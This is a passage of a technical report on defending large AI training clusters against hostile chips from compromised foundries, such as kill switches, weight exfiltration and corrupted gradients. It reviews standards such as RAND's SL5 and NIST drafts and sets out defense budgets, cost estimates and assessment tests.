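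None of these measures stops every internal counter. Accelerators already have fuses, and a foundry could add a few more so that a trojan could keep a record of each month of operation, or each restart, that survives power cuts. Some trojans, such as the fast-aging circuit that Becker and colleagues mention, don't count anything. Power resets also rule out a timer only up to the length of the test, and few buyers can test a chip for three years before using it.

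### The H20 dispute and location checks

Governments already take seriously the possibility that chips could be disabled remotely. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market, could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, cited American AI experts, not a test of the chips, for the claim that Nvidia had mature "remote shutdown" technology. Under Chinese law, a summons is not normally a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

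Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening. Its security chief, David Reber Jr., then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs have no kill switches and shouldn't get any, because a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. The denial is credible as a statement about Nvidia's intentions, since a discovered switch would ruin its business in China. But customers can't check it, and Nvidia can't rule out a change that a foundry made without its knowledge.

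Reber was also answering American lawmakers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks on whether exported AI chips have been smuggled. A news report in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the original bill left room for remote kill switches later. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement and allows periodic audits instead of location signals from the chip.

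The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. In mid-November 2026, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defense act, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

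A location check would act as a kill switch only if someone added a rule that stops the chip when a check fails. A cluster without outside connections would fail every check that relies on signals, so such a rule would stop its chips. An operator who wants an isolated cluster therefore has a practical reason to prefer audits.

### How clusters recover from ordinary failures

Since an operator can't rule out a hidden counter, training has to survive chip failures. It already survives a few every day. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97 percent of the time. It checks network cards every 30 seconds and GPUs every 10 seconds. When it finds a fault, it removes the machine, or a whole group of suspects if it can't tell which one is bad, and activates a standby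 machine that has already passed its tests.

ByteRobust also saves a checkpoint after every step, with an overhead of less than 0.9 percent, so a restart loses only about one step. Older practice was to save every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. ByteRobust stores each GPU's state in the main memory of its own server and of a second server outside the groups that GPU works with, so removing a whole group doesn't destroy both copies.

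In *FAILBENCH*, Aljbab and Barrak compared recovery methods on eight GPUs. Six of the eight configurations they tested stopped completely when one worker died, and the remaining workers took about 600 seconds to detect the failure. That delay was the default timeout in PyTorch, a common training program. Setting the timeout to 30 seconds in one of these configurations cut the delay to 30 seconds. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a crash meant repeating about 50 steps, which took 5.6 seconds for their small model. One method saves nothing until a warning arrives and then needs about 0.9 seconds, so it is useless against a kill switch that gives no warning.

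*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) addresses failures in which the training program crashes but the GPU still works. It keeps the model's state in GPU memory outside the training program and has a replacement program waiting on the same machine.

| System | Hardware | Recovery time | Lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRobust | 9,600 GPUs in production, 16,384 in tests | 10 seconds for an unavailable GPU; 71 minutes on average for undefined numerical results | About one step |
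| FailBench | 8 GPUs | 17 milliseconds from memory or 155 from disk, by calculation, to reload the state alone | About 50 steps |
| Leto | 6 and 72 GPUs | 16 to 19 seconds on one model, against 88 for the best alternative | No completed steps |

Kim and colleagues also simulated 131,072 GPUs with a failure every ten minutes, and Leto kept them productive more than 95 percent of the time if every GPU remained usable. When a GPU fails permanently, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints and spares. Leto would therefore work well against a kill switch that only hangs the chip until the next restart, but not against one that disables it permanently.

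### Losing every chip of one type

All of this planning assumes that failures are scattered. ByteRobust sizes its pool of spare machines based on the observation that machines usually fail independently. If each of 1,024 machines has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day, four spares are enough on more than 99 percent of days, and Wan and colleagues used four at that size. Their "catastrophic" case was a failed network switch that took out 32 machines, or 3 percent. At the same odds, with independent failures, the chance of losing 410 machines in one day is less than 1 in 10⁹⁰⁰. That calculation doesn't apply to a kill switch in 40 percent of the accelerators, because one event stops them all.

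Suppose the cluster's 20,480 accelerators train ten replicas of a 405-billion-parameter model, with 2,048 accelerators per replica, and one supplier made the accelerators for four of the replicas. At noon, all 8,192 of that supplier's chips stop.

The other six replicas still hold the whole model, but they hang in the next all-reduce until it times out. The software then has to form new communication groups without the dead replicas and divide the same amount of text per step among six replicas instead of ten. Each replica processes 1.67 times as much text per step, so training continues at 60 percent of its former speed.

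The optimizer's running averages and high-precision weights, 4.9 terabytes in all, may also have to be redistributed. If the operator had spread a single copy over all ten replicas, 40 percent of it was in the disabled accelerators' memory. As long as the CPUs and network cards still work, the software can restore the lost data from backups in the servers' main memory and spread the full copy over the 12,288 remaining accelerators, whose shares grow from 237 to 395 megabytes each. If the network cards had stopped instead, those backups would be unreachable, so the operator also needs recent checkpoints in storage that doesn't depend on the same cards. A simple addition to ByteRobust's rule would be to put each backup on a server with another supplier's chips.

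If every replica uses chips from both suppliers, switching off one supplier's chips stops all ten replicas. The remaining accelerators are enough for six new replicas, provided they have enough memory, but engineers have to divide the layers again and run some of them on chips that have never run them before. This might take hours if the operator has already tested that configuration, but could take weeks otherwise.

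Tampering could also affect a single production batch whose chips are mixed in with good ones. If 40 percent of the chips fail at random positions, only 1.7 percent of eight-GPU servers still have all eight working. Operators should therefore record batch numbers and keep each batch together in whole racks.

Automatic recovery can make a mass failure worse. If a value in the data triggered the shutdown, restarting from the last checkpoint feeds the same text to the replacement chips and disables them too. After a sudden mass failure of one chip type, the software should keep the remaining spares of that type powered down and skip the text that the cluster was processing. Engineers can then replay that text on one spare to see whether it fails.

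Spares of the same type may be worthless anyway. Replacing 8,192 accelerators means filling 114 racks with a different type, or with new chips from corrected masks. An operator with suitable accelerators elsewhere might move them within weeks. A new order would probably take many months, because making advanced chips is slow and other customers may have lost theirs on the same day. If the run had 60 days of full-speed work left, the delay would affect it as follows:

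| Replacements start work after | Days from the failure to the end of the run |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 72 |
| 60 days | 84 |
| 90 days | 96 |
| Never | 100 |

Replacements that take three months to arrive would shorten this run by only four days. Finishing the run depends almost entirely on the six surviving replicas and on whether the engineers have practiced running without the other four.

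## What the highest security levels for model weights require of untrusted chips

Operators who don't want to design every defense themselves have few existing standards to follow. The most demanding ones derive from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, which also proposed the monthly cap on outgoing data.

### RAND's benchmark

RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined each security level by the class it should stop. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, and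 that access could plausibly include employees at a chip factory.

RAND's requirements for hardware become stricter at each level:

| Level | Main rules for hardware | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Consider security when buying | 2 |
| 4 | Audit the source code and validate the hardware as secure | 4 |
| 5 | Use only hardware developed in-house or by an extremely reliable source, and formally verify key components | 8 |

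Developing chips in-house offers only limited protection. Google designs its own TPUs, for example, but it doesn't run a foundry, so another company manufactures them.

Formal verification has a similar gap. It proves mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input. This is much stronger evidence than testing, and it can rule out a back door that a dishonest designer put into the circuit. But the proof covers only the design. The dopant trojan of Becker and colleagues changed the chip without changing the design files, so formal verification would not have detected it.

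The eight layers help only if one compromise can't defeat them all. If an attacker has an independent 30 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all eight is about 1 in 15,000. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the accelerators are hostile, and all eight layers depend on them, the attacker's chance rises to about 1 in 100. If three of the layers keep working even when the accelerators are hostile, it falls to about 1 in 3,000. These percentages are only illustrative, but an operator should count how many layers would still work if the accelerators were hostile.

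RAND proposes a sealed device for running finished models, based on the hardware security module (HSM) that banks and others use to store cryptographic keys. An HSM signs or decrypts data with its keys but never releases them. If a separate chip from another foundry controlled the device's only output, that chip could restrain a hostile accelerator inside the device.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered only the theft of weights, so a system could fully meet its definition of SL5 and still contain chips with a kill switch.

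### The SL5 Standard and its weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is turning the benchmark into a standard. Its preliminary draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and was published as a paper that May. The task force wants AI labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. That may be too late for the draft's main use case, a lab close to fully automating AI research. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs will probably not reach SL5 before such automation unless something changes.

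The draft therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. Unlike RAND's benchmark, it aims to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, though most of its requirements for accelerators concern secrecy.

The design centers on weight enclaves, which are isolated areas within the SL5 network, each in a single building. The network as a whole has no connection to the outside. Any system that needs the weights, including for training, must run in an enclave and may execute only tested and signed code. Researchers can try out other code elsewhere on the network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, but the draft does not set the exact limit.

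Enclaves in different buildings can't have a direct network connection. Data too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which would make training across several sites very slow. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of a reinforcement learning run that exchanges gradients by drive once a day. They list the ban on direct connections among their main open questions, because they aren't sure whether several encryptors in a row could secure a long-distance link against a state attacker.

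### The accelerator as its own security domain

Inside an enclave, the draft assumes that an attacker may control the host, which is the server's CPU and its software. Each accelerator has to protect itself:

1. Data arrives encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to part of its memory before decrypting the data there.
2. It runs only code with a valid signature. This applies to the small programs that carry out individual operations as well as to the firmware.
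3. It encrypts the results before it lets the host read that memory again.
4. When it sends data to another accelerator, the two first verify each other's identity, and the data crosses the link encrypted.

Even if every program is signed, a hostile host could run approved operations in an order that leaks data. An operation that copies memory and one that writes output may each be harmless, but together they could export weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The accelerator's firmware can refuse any sequence that the operator hasn't approved, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or engineers can merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that no combination of these leaks data. The merged programs don't depend on the chip vendor but may be harder to build. The draft leaves open whether either remedy is practical for training.

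Commercial chips don't yet meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the CPU, so the accelerator isn't independent of its host. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A lab that wants stronger protections has to request them while the vendor is still designing the chip. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

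### If the accelerator is the hostile chip

These features would be a large improvement in cases A and B, where the switches or network cards are hostile. In case C, they protect the wrong party:

| Feature | What it is meant to stop | What it does for a hostile accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | A compromised CPU or operating system | Keeps the host from seeing what the accelerator does |
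| Link encryption | Spying by switches and network cards | Hides leaked data from chips that could have inspected it |
| Identity key installed at the factory | Counterfeits | Confirms that the chip is genuine, which it is |
| Firmware signed by the manufacturer | Altered firmware | Runs approved firmware on altered circuits |
| Tamper protection | Someone who opens the chip in the data center | Makes it harder for the operator to examine the chip |

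The draft moves trust from the host to the accelerator, so a trojan inserted by a foundry would be inside the trusted computing base. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can "install hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms." They propose that chip providers use anti-tamper technology throughout design and manufacturing. This could make it harder for an outsider to interfere, but a hostile foundry would apply part of that technology itself.

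The testing rules don't rule out a trojan built into the chip. Before accepting a delivery, the operator has to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that they block the host, produce valid attestation reports and reject unsigned firmware, but a chip with a dormant trojan would pass these tests. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with techniques such as radiography, material analysis and electrical testing. X-rays can reveal a part that someone added or swapped inside the package, but not a few altered transistors among billions.

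Supplier diversity could help more, but the draft requires it for critical components only "where feasible." If the market offers too few suppliers, the operator can use other measures to reduce the risk. The draft firmly requires two suppliers only for the network encryptors between buildings, under the NSA's Rule of Two. Those suppliers only have to be different companies, so two brands of encryptor with chips from the same foundry would comply. The draft also mentions the Trusted Foundry program as a possible source of some components, but a private company can use it only with the government's cooperation.

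The enclave's limit on outgoing data is the requirement most likely to hold up in a foundry attack, because it works even if the accelerator is compromised. But it depends on the device that enforces it, which the two-supplier rule doesn't cover. The standard would be much stronger in case D if it defined a different supplier as one that uses a different foundry, and applied the two-supplier rule to the bandwidth limiter as well as the encryptors. Both devices are simple compared with an accelerator, so these changes would cost little.

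### Why finished models are easier to protect

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic, at least about inference, which means running a trained model. It proposes purpose-built SL5 inference facilities and concludes that operators could build them today with proven technology. The design separates the facility into strict partitions, uses one-way data diodes and components with as few features as possible, and relies on formally verified protocols where data crosses between partitions.

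Inference is easier to partition than training. The weights don't change, so they can enter once and never need to leave. Inference also has no gradients to add up across the cluster and no checkpoints to save. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fits in a single rack of 72 accelerators if each sets aside 14 gigabytes for it, so the operator can run a separate copy in each rack with no fast network between racks.

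The output is also tiny. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 kilobytes, while the gradient in the Llama example takes 810 gigabytes at every step, about 200 million times as much. A slow, simple gateway, perhaps one small enough to verify formally, could handle the answers but not the traffic of a large all-reduce.

Fixed software also helps, because an operator can spend months checking a program that will then run unchanged. By contrast, researchers keep adjusting a training run and need access to it when something goes wrong. RAND acknowledges that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make the design too inflexible for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

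A hostile accelerator in such a facility could still hide data in its answers, give wrong answers or shut down. The partitions mainly limit how quickly it could leak the weights. They can't protect weights that a thief already copied during training, so a lab gains little from a secure inference site unless its training cluster has comparable protection.

### Plans for government help

The lead author of RAND's 2024 report, Sella Nevo, has proposed a government program to make SL5 possible. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay that was public by August 2025, wants US agencies to develop the necessary tools within a few years, so that labs can adopt them quickly if they become necessary. The hardware part of the proposal has four elements:

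- The government would help chip companies adopt anti-tamper and emission-control technology, including some that it has so far kept to itself, and set up laboratories for attacking AI hardware.
- The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund secure components and take them beyond the laboratory stage.
- The Commerce Department would map the supply chain, tracking each component from the factory to the data center and identifying parts with only one source.
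- Based on that map, the government could list trusted suppliers, support domestic production of critical parts and keep a strategic reserve of them.

The map would be especially useful to a cluster designer, who often can't find out which foundry made the chips in a switch or encryptor. The reserve looks less useful against a foundry attack, unless it includes chips from different foundries. Domestic production would make the factory harder for a foreign state to reach, but it wouldn't make the chips easier to inspect.

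Nevo also suggests starting with small pilot facilities for inference, then building full-scale SL5 data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these data centers, and private partners would help run them. RAND's 2026 design is consistent with that sequence, and RAND's call for detailed design and prototyping suggests that the work was still at an early stage.

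NIST has begun more general work with SP 800-239, an initial public draft by Guo and Tomlinson released in July 2026 and open for comment from July 27 to September 25. It analyzes threats and gives basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines, so an operator can't yet certify a cluster against it. Guo and Tomlinson write that there are no established standards for AI data center security. A NIST workshop agenda published in July also lists talks on the SL5 overlay and on a RAND standard for Level 3 (NIST, 2026).

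In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson recommend combining zero trust, hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, which processes data in a protected area of a chip. Although zero trust means trusting nothing by default, they describe a hardware root of trust as "inherently trusted." That is reasonable against the firmware attacks they discuss, but it exempts from zero trust the component that a foundry might target first. They also leave supply-chain security to a separate NIST effort. Their advice on recovering from failures, such as recomputing only the lost part of a training step, assumes that most of the hardware still works.

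### Three answers to the problem of trust

Of the plans above, RAND's 2024 benchmark and Nevo's supplier lists would restrict purchases to a few carefully vetted companies, while the SL5 Standard would build more security into the accelerator. Cankaya's 2026 design for MIRI instead treats advanced chips as untrustworthy and controls what surrounds them.

The strongest argument for vetting suppliers is that the operator can use the fastest chips without changing them. Vetting can also keep out counterfeits and suppliers with obvious ties to a hostile state. A major foundry has a strong incentive to guard its production lines, because it could lose most of its customers over a single proven trojan. But the operator is vetting companies, and a trojan might require only a few well-placed employees at an otherwise reliable one. A short list of approved suppliers also concentrates the risk if they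 all use the same foundry. Cankaya doubts that commercial vendors can defend themselves against foreign governments, let alone their own.

Building security into the accelerator removes a large amount of software, along with the CPU and the people who administer it, from the trusted computing base. Known supply-chain incidents have mostly involved software and firmware, so this approach would probably stop more real attacks than any defense against foundries. It would also protect every buyer of the chip. However, the protection depends entirely on the accelerator. Operators also can't add the missing features to chips they have already installed, and have to wait years for the vendor to design new ones.

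Cankaya's approach is the only one of these that doesn't depend on a trustworthy accelerator. He argues that a party should never trust a chip that wasn't made and assembled in its own country, even after inspecting it. Under this rule, a US lab couldn't trust an accelerator that TSMC made in Taiwan. The protection comes from diodes, fiber splitters, enclosures and repeated calculations. The design is meant to fit around existing hardware within weeks or months. Cankaya thinks political and commercial acceptance will depend on a cost below 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

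This approach still needs a supplier for a few trusted chips, which is a weakness. A government may have a domestic factory for simple chips, but an AI lab has to buy them. The design, which is still a working draft, is also meant for checking compliance with a treaty, so it relies on deterrence, which works less well against a state that wants to steal a model or stop a training run. Cankaya raises the possibility that such a state could build a replica of the defenses and practice on it first.

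A lab that has to buy chips now should rely on vetting for the accelerators, since it has little alternative, and spend extra effort on the simple chips around them. It should still ask vendors for the SL5 features, because compromised software is the more likely threat.

Built-in security and outside controls conflict in one place, because a gateway can't inspect data that the accelerator has encrypted. The operator can avoid most of it by giving the gateway the keys for final outputs only. Gradients and activations would stay encrypted between accelerators. The much smaller stream of logs or answers would pass through the gateway, a chip from another foundry that can read the stream, round off the numbers and count every byte.

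## Matching defenses to threats and adding up their cost

No single defense covers all three payloads. Each mark in the table holds only under the condition next to it.

| Defense | Kill switch | Data theft | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | Does nothing | Prevents, if the chips on the path lack the keys | Detects changes made on the path, if the receiver is honest |
| Isolated management network | Limits, if the trigger has to come from outside | Limits, if no hostile chip bridges the two networks | Does nothing |
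| Output cap | Does nothing | Limits, if the data is large and the limiter is honest | Does nothing |
| Shielding and jamming | Does nothing | Limits, if nobody puts a receiver inside the shield | Does nothing |
| Sampled recomputation | Does nothing | Does nothing | Detects, if the checker lacks the trojan and many results are false |
| Freivalds' check | Does nothing | Does nothing | Detects, if the checker is honest and its random numbers are secret |
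| Robust aggregation | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits, if most replicas are honest |
| Separate security chips | Limits, if cutting the power resets the timer | Limits, if they withhold keys the accelerator doesn't need | Does nothing |
| Mixed suppliers | Limits, if each supplier's chips can train alone | Does nothing, and lets more chips see the weights | Detects, if the operator compares the suppliers' results |
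| Backups and practiced recovery | Limits, if enough unaffected chips remain | Does nothing | Limits, if a checkpoint from before the error survives |

Link encryption is the only defense that prevents a payload outright, and it does so only against chips that don't have the keys. None of the defenses detects a kill switch before it activates.

### Verdicts for the four cases

In case A, where only the switches are hostile, an operator can protect the cluster well. Encryption in the network cards prevents data theft and tampering on the scale-out network at little cost. Using a second brand of switch on parallel paths preserves half the bandwidth if the first brand's switches stop forwarding traffic.

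Guarding against the scale-up switches slows training more, because the accelerators have to do the encrypting. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight B200 GPUs with Nvidia's protected mode on and off. With it on, each step took 13 percent longer for a dense model with 41 billion parameters and 11 percent longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. When the dense model used 8-bit numbers, the slowdown was 24 percent. The researchers attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

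NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance. Asad and Grunseid's results agree with that figure for running finished models, which lost 1 to 3 percent, but not for training. They tested only one server, so the loss in a large cluster could differ. The encryption may also achieve little if one foundry makes both the accelerators and the scale-up switches, because that foundry could tamper with either.

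Case B adds hostile network cards, and protection against theft becomes possible but slow. In Nvidia's protected mode, a network card can't read or write GPU memory directly, which is the isolation this case calls for. But the data then has to go through the CPU, over an encrypted path that Asad and Grunseid measured at about 10 GB/s per GPU, and software on the CPU has to encrypt it again before the card gets it. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across servers. If this path were the only bottleneck, an all-reduce that takes 16 milliseconds at 50 GB/s would take 78 milliseconds.

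TDISP, an upcoming standard, would restore the direct path by admitting the network card to the protected area. That would help most operators, but it is unsuitable for an operator who thinks the card is hostile.

Protection in case C is partial. The hostile accelerators have the weights in plaintext, so the operator can only limit how fast the weights leave the building. Wrong results are easier to deal with, because an uncompromised checker can catch them if the attack needs many of them. If the cluster has only one type of accelerator, triggering a kill switch in it ends the run, whatever other defenses the operator has bought.

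In case D, the defenses depend almost entirely on a few simple chips from another foundry: the output gateway, the encryptors, the random number generator and the chip that compares results. These chips still let the operator slow the theft of weights and catch many wrong results, and none of the marks in the table is reliable without them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies that would all have to be free of tampering, and suggests that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with insecure AI chips. That is plausible for theft, which requires a way to get data out of the cluster, but much less so for a shutdown, which may need only a timer.

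### A 100,000-accelerator cluster on three budgets

Suppose a cluster of 100,000 accelerators uses 98,304 of them for 48 replicas of 2,048 each and keeps the other 1,696 as spares. MIRI assumes that a 72-accelerator rack costs $4 million, so the cluster would cost about $5.6 billion. One percent of its throughput is then worth 1,000 accelerators, or about $56 million.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
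| Defenses | Scale-out encryption, isolated management, output caps | Low, plus sampled recomputation on a second supplier's chips and separate security chips | Middle, plus replicas from three suppliers and robust aggregation |
| Lost throughput | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4–26% |
| Extra hardware cost | 0.1% | 2.3% | 12% |
| Both, in accelerators | 1,400 | 4,500 | 16,500–38,000 |
| Added staff (assumed) | 15 | 45 | 100 |
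| Delay before the first run (assumed) | 2 months | 6 months | 12–18 months |

For the low budget, the table assumes a total loss of 1 percent. Encryption headers take up 0.6 percent of the bandwidth for large packets, slower repairs account for 0.3 percent, and the remaining 0.1 percent is an assumed allowance for gateways and separate management switches. Encrypting the scale-up network as well would reduce throughput by another 10 to 12 percent at the measured rates for the two models, so this budget leaves it out.

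With the middle budget, the operator uses a second supplier's chips to recheck 1 percent of the work. This requires 2,000 accelerators if matching the first supplier's rounding makes each check take twice as long. The factor of two is a guess. If checks took 20 times as long, the operator would need 20,000 accelerators and should check a smaller sample or use Freivalds' check. The security chips add 0.2 percent to the cost, assuming $100 per accelerator.

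These chips also slow every restart, because an accelerator has to prove its identity before it gets its keys. Kim and colleagues cite a projection of one failure every 0.23 hours in a job with 131,072 GPUs. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job with 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. If each restart took ten seconds longer, the cluster would lose 0.9 percent of its time.

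In the high budget, each supplier provides 16 replicas. For the table, we assume that mixing suppliers reduces throughput by 2 percent, close to the loss Hu and colleagues measured in a much smaller system. We also assume that the second and third suppliers' accelerators cost 15 percent more for the same training speed, which adds 10 percent to the hardware bill.

The range for lost throughput is wide because the loss depends on the aggregation rule. Krum would tolerate 16 bad replicas out of 48, but it uses only one replica's gradient and so loses most of the benefit of training on 48 different batches of text. A trimmed mean that drops the 16 highest and 16 lowest values for each weight keeps more of that benefit. If the noise in the gradients follows a normal distribution, the trimmed mean has about 1.29 times the variance of a plain average, and offsetting the extra variance could take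 up to 29 percent more text. The loss would be smaller if each step already used so much text that noise hardly mattered.

Even the high budget doesn't include running the same work on all three suppliers' chips and settling the result by vote. *SPARe* (2026), which studies training on more than 100,000 GPUs, reports that plain replication lengthens training in proportion to the number of copies. Its own scheme improved training time by 40 to 50 percent, but it's designed for machines that crash, not ones that return false results.

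Most operators should choose the middle budget, which is enough to detect sustained tampering with results by the main supplier's accelerators and costs about a quarter of the high budget's lowest cost. The high budget's one advantage over the middle budget is that 32 replicas continue at two-thirds of the full speed if one supplier's chips all stop. A developer that already uses three suppliers' chips would pay much less for this than the table suggests, because it already has the software and the engineers. For anyone else, a year's delay could matter more than all the expense.

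### How the defenses interfere with each other

Guo and Tomlinson recommend watching the communication patterns inside a cluster for signs of an attack, but a monitor can no longer read the messages once the links are encrypted. Nvidia's protected mode also turns off detailed GPU profiling and precise event timing because these could leak protected data. Without them, engineers have a harder time finding out why one accelerator is slow or gives odd results. The operator can give a separately made checker the keys to a small, randomly chosen share of the traffic, but that checker then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

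Adding suppliers gives more chips access to the weights, which raises the risk of a leak. The middle budget largely avoids this risk because the second supplier's accelerators only check results, so their output can be tightly limited. Data can enter their pool through a one-way link, and a simple comparison chip needs to send out only one bit per check, indicating a match or mismatch, which comes to 100 bits per second at 100 checks per second. A malicious accelerator in the pool could leak data by faking mismatches, but every mismatch triggers an investigation. In the high budget, all three suppliers' accelerators exchange full gradients, so their output can't be limited this way.

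Robust aggregation can add a lot of traffic. If every accelerator collected all 48 versions of its slice, it would receive 24 times as much data as in a ring all-reduce. Under the high budget, the accelerators therefore share the work of combining the versions, and the random-vector check of Gorbunov and colleagues is used to detect any that do it incorrectly.

Isolation slows repairs because the vendor's engineers can't log in remotely, and guards have to screen parts and escort technicians. Suppose 20 of the 80 daily failures need a physical repair, each takes eight accelerators out of service, and isolation adds two days to each repair. An extra 320 accelerators are then idle at any time, which is the 0.3 percent in the low budget.

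Variety can also weaken security directly. In its control on diversity, which Thiergart and colleagues include in the SL5 Standard, NIST warns that added complexity can lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations. For example, staff who have to follow three firmware update procedures instead of one have more chances to make a mistake.

### What to buy first

Ranked by protection per unit of cost, the steps are:

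1. Isolate the management network. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise there can cascade across the whole cluster, and a separate network costs very little.
2. Cap outgoing data with a gateway from an unaffected foundry. This is the only cheap measure that still limits theft in case D.
3. Encrypt the scale-out network.
4. Buy scale-out switches from two suppliers and put them on parallel paths.
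5. Recheck a sample of the work on another supplier's chips.
6. Add separate security chips.
7. Shield the racks.
8. Encrypt the scale-up network.
9. Divide the replicas among three suppliers.

Shielding the racks ranks low, even though parts for the 174 eight-rack enclosures this cluster would fill would cost only $6 million to $26 million. If every accelerator is hostile, a leak of 5 kilobits per second from each enclosure is enough to send out a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters in about a week. Cleaning the optical signals at each enclosure would cost more than the enclosures. For pre-training, MIRI expects the cleaning to add a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. An operator who mainly fears the theft of keys, or a receiver planted in the building, may still want to shield the racks earlier.

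The order of purchase differs from this ranking, because some of the lower steps are impossible to add later. IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it. Before ordering hardware, the operator has to settle:

- which chips will encrypt, and where their keys come from
- which foundry makes the gateway, the encryptors and the security chips
- whether the boards give the security chips their own power supply and reset lines
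- whether each supplier's accelerators have enough memory to run a full replica without the others
- whether the building has room for two parallel networks and for shielding

Security features inside the accelerator need the most lead time, because vendors have to design them in years ahead. Operators can wait until the cluster is running to set the exact output cap, the share of work to recheck, the aggregation rule and the schedule for power-cycling racks.

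### Four tests that need no trojan

Because an assessor can't order a chip with a real trojan, the following tests imitate what one would do. The assessor should start each test without warning the operations team.

**To inject wrong gradients**, the assessor uses software to change the results of selected accelerators, then waits for an alarm. The assessor can base the test on *TrainSDC*, in which Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values on one worker in 1 percent of training steps. Some of the most damaging errors were in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much attention a model pays to each earlier token. These errors barely moved the loss at first but left the largest change at the end of training, so a normal loss curve shouldn't count as a pass.

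The injected errors also need to vary. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated GPU faults at the level of logic gates and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Other faults turned values into zero, infinity or an invalid number. An attacker would also choose small errors that all push in the same direction.

A common shortcut is to turn fault injection off during recomputation, which would make the test too easy because a trojan could make the same error again. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults about once every 100 steps and recomputed any suspicious step with injection off. The final loss stayed close to normal, and detection lengthened each step of the largest model by only 0.6 percent. The assessor should instead keep injection on for every accelerator of the tested type, including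 those that repeat the work.

Passing the test shows that the alarm works and that it identifies the right type of chip. With a 1 percent sample, the assessor has to corrupt about 300 operations for a 95 percent chance of an alarm. The test doesn't prove that the second supplier's chips are trustworthy, or that the system would catch a single false result.

**To test tampering by a switch,** the assessor replaces one scale-out switch with a programmable one that alters, replays, delays and drops packets and records everything it forwards. The receivers should reject every altered or replayed packet. If the software adds numbers in a fixed order, the resulting weights should match those of an undisturbed run bit for bit. The assessor also sends a known pattern through the network and searches the recording for it.

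Passing the test shows that encryption is on and that the receivers check the tags, but not that the keys are unpredictable. Traffic encrypted under one of only four billion possible keys looks just as random as traffic encrypted under an unpredictable one. The test also doesn't cover the network cards or the scale-up switches, because they are hard to replace with a test device.

To test the loss of one supplier's pool, the assessor cuts power to all of that supplier's accelerators at once, including the spares, and keeps it off for several days. In the high budget, the other 32 replicas should resume from a recent step and reach about two-thirds of the original speed. In the other two budgets, disabling the main supplier's accelerators stops training, so the assessor measures how long the operator takes to restart elsewhere. The assessor should repeat the test with the network cards.

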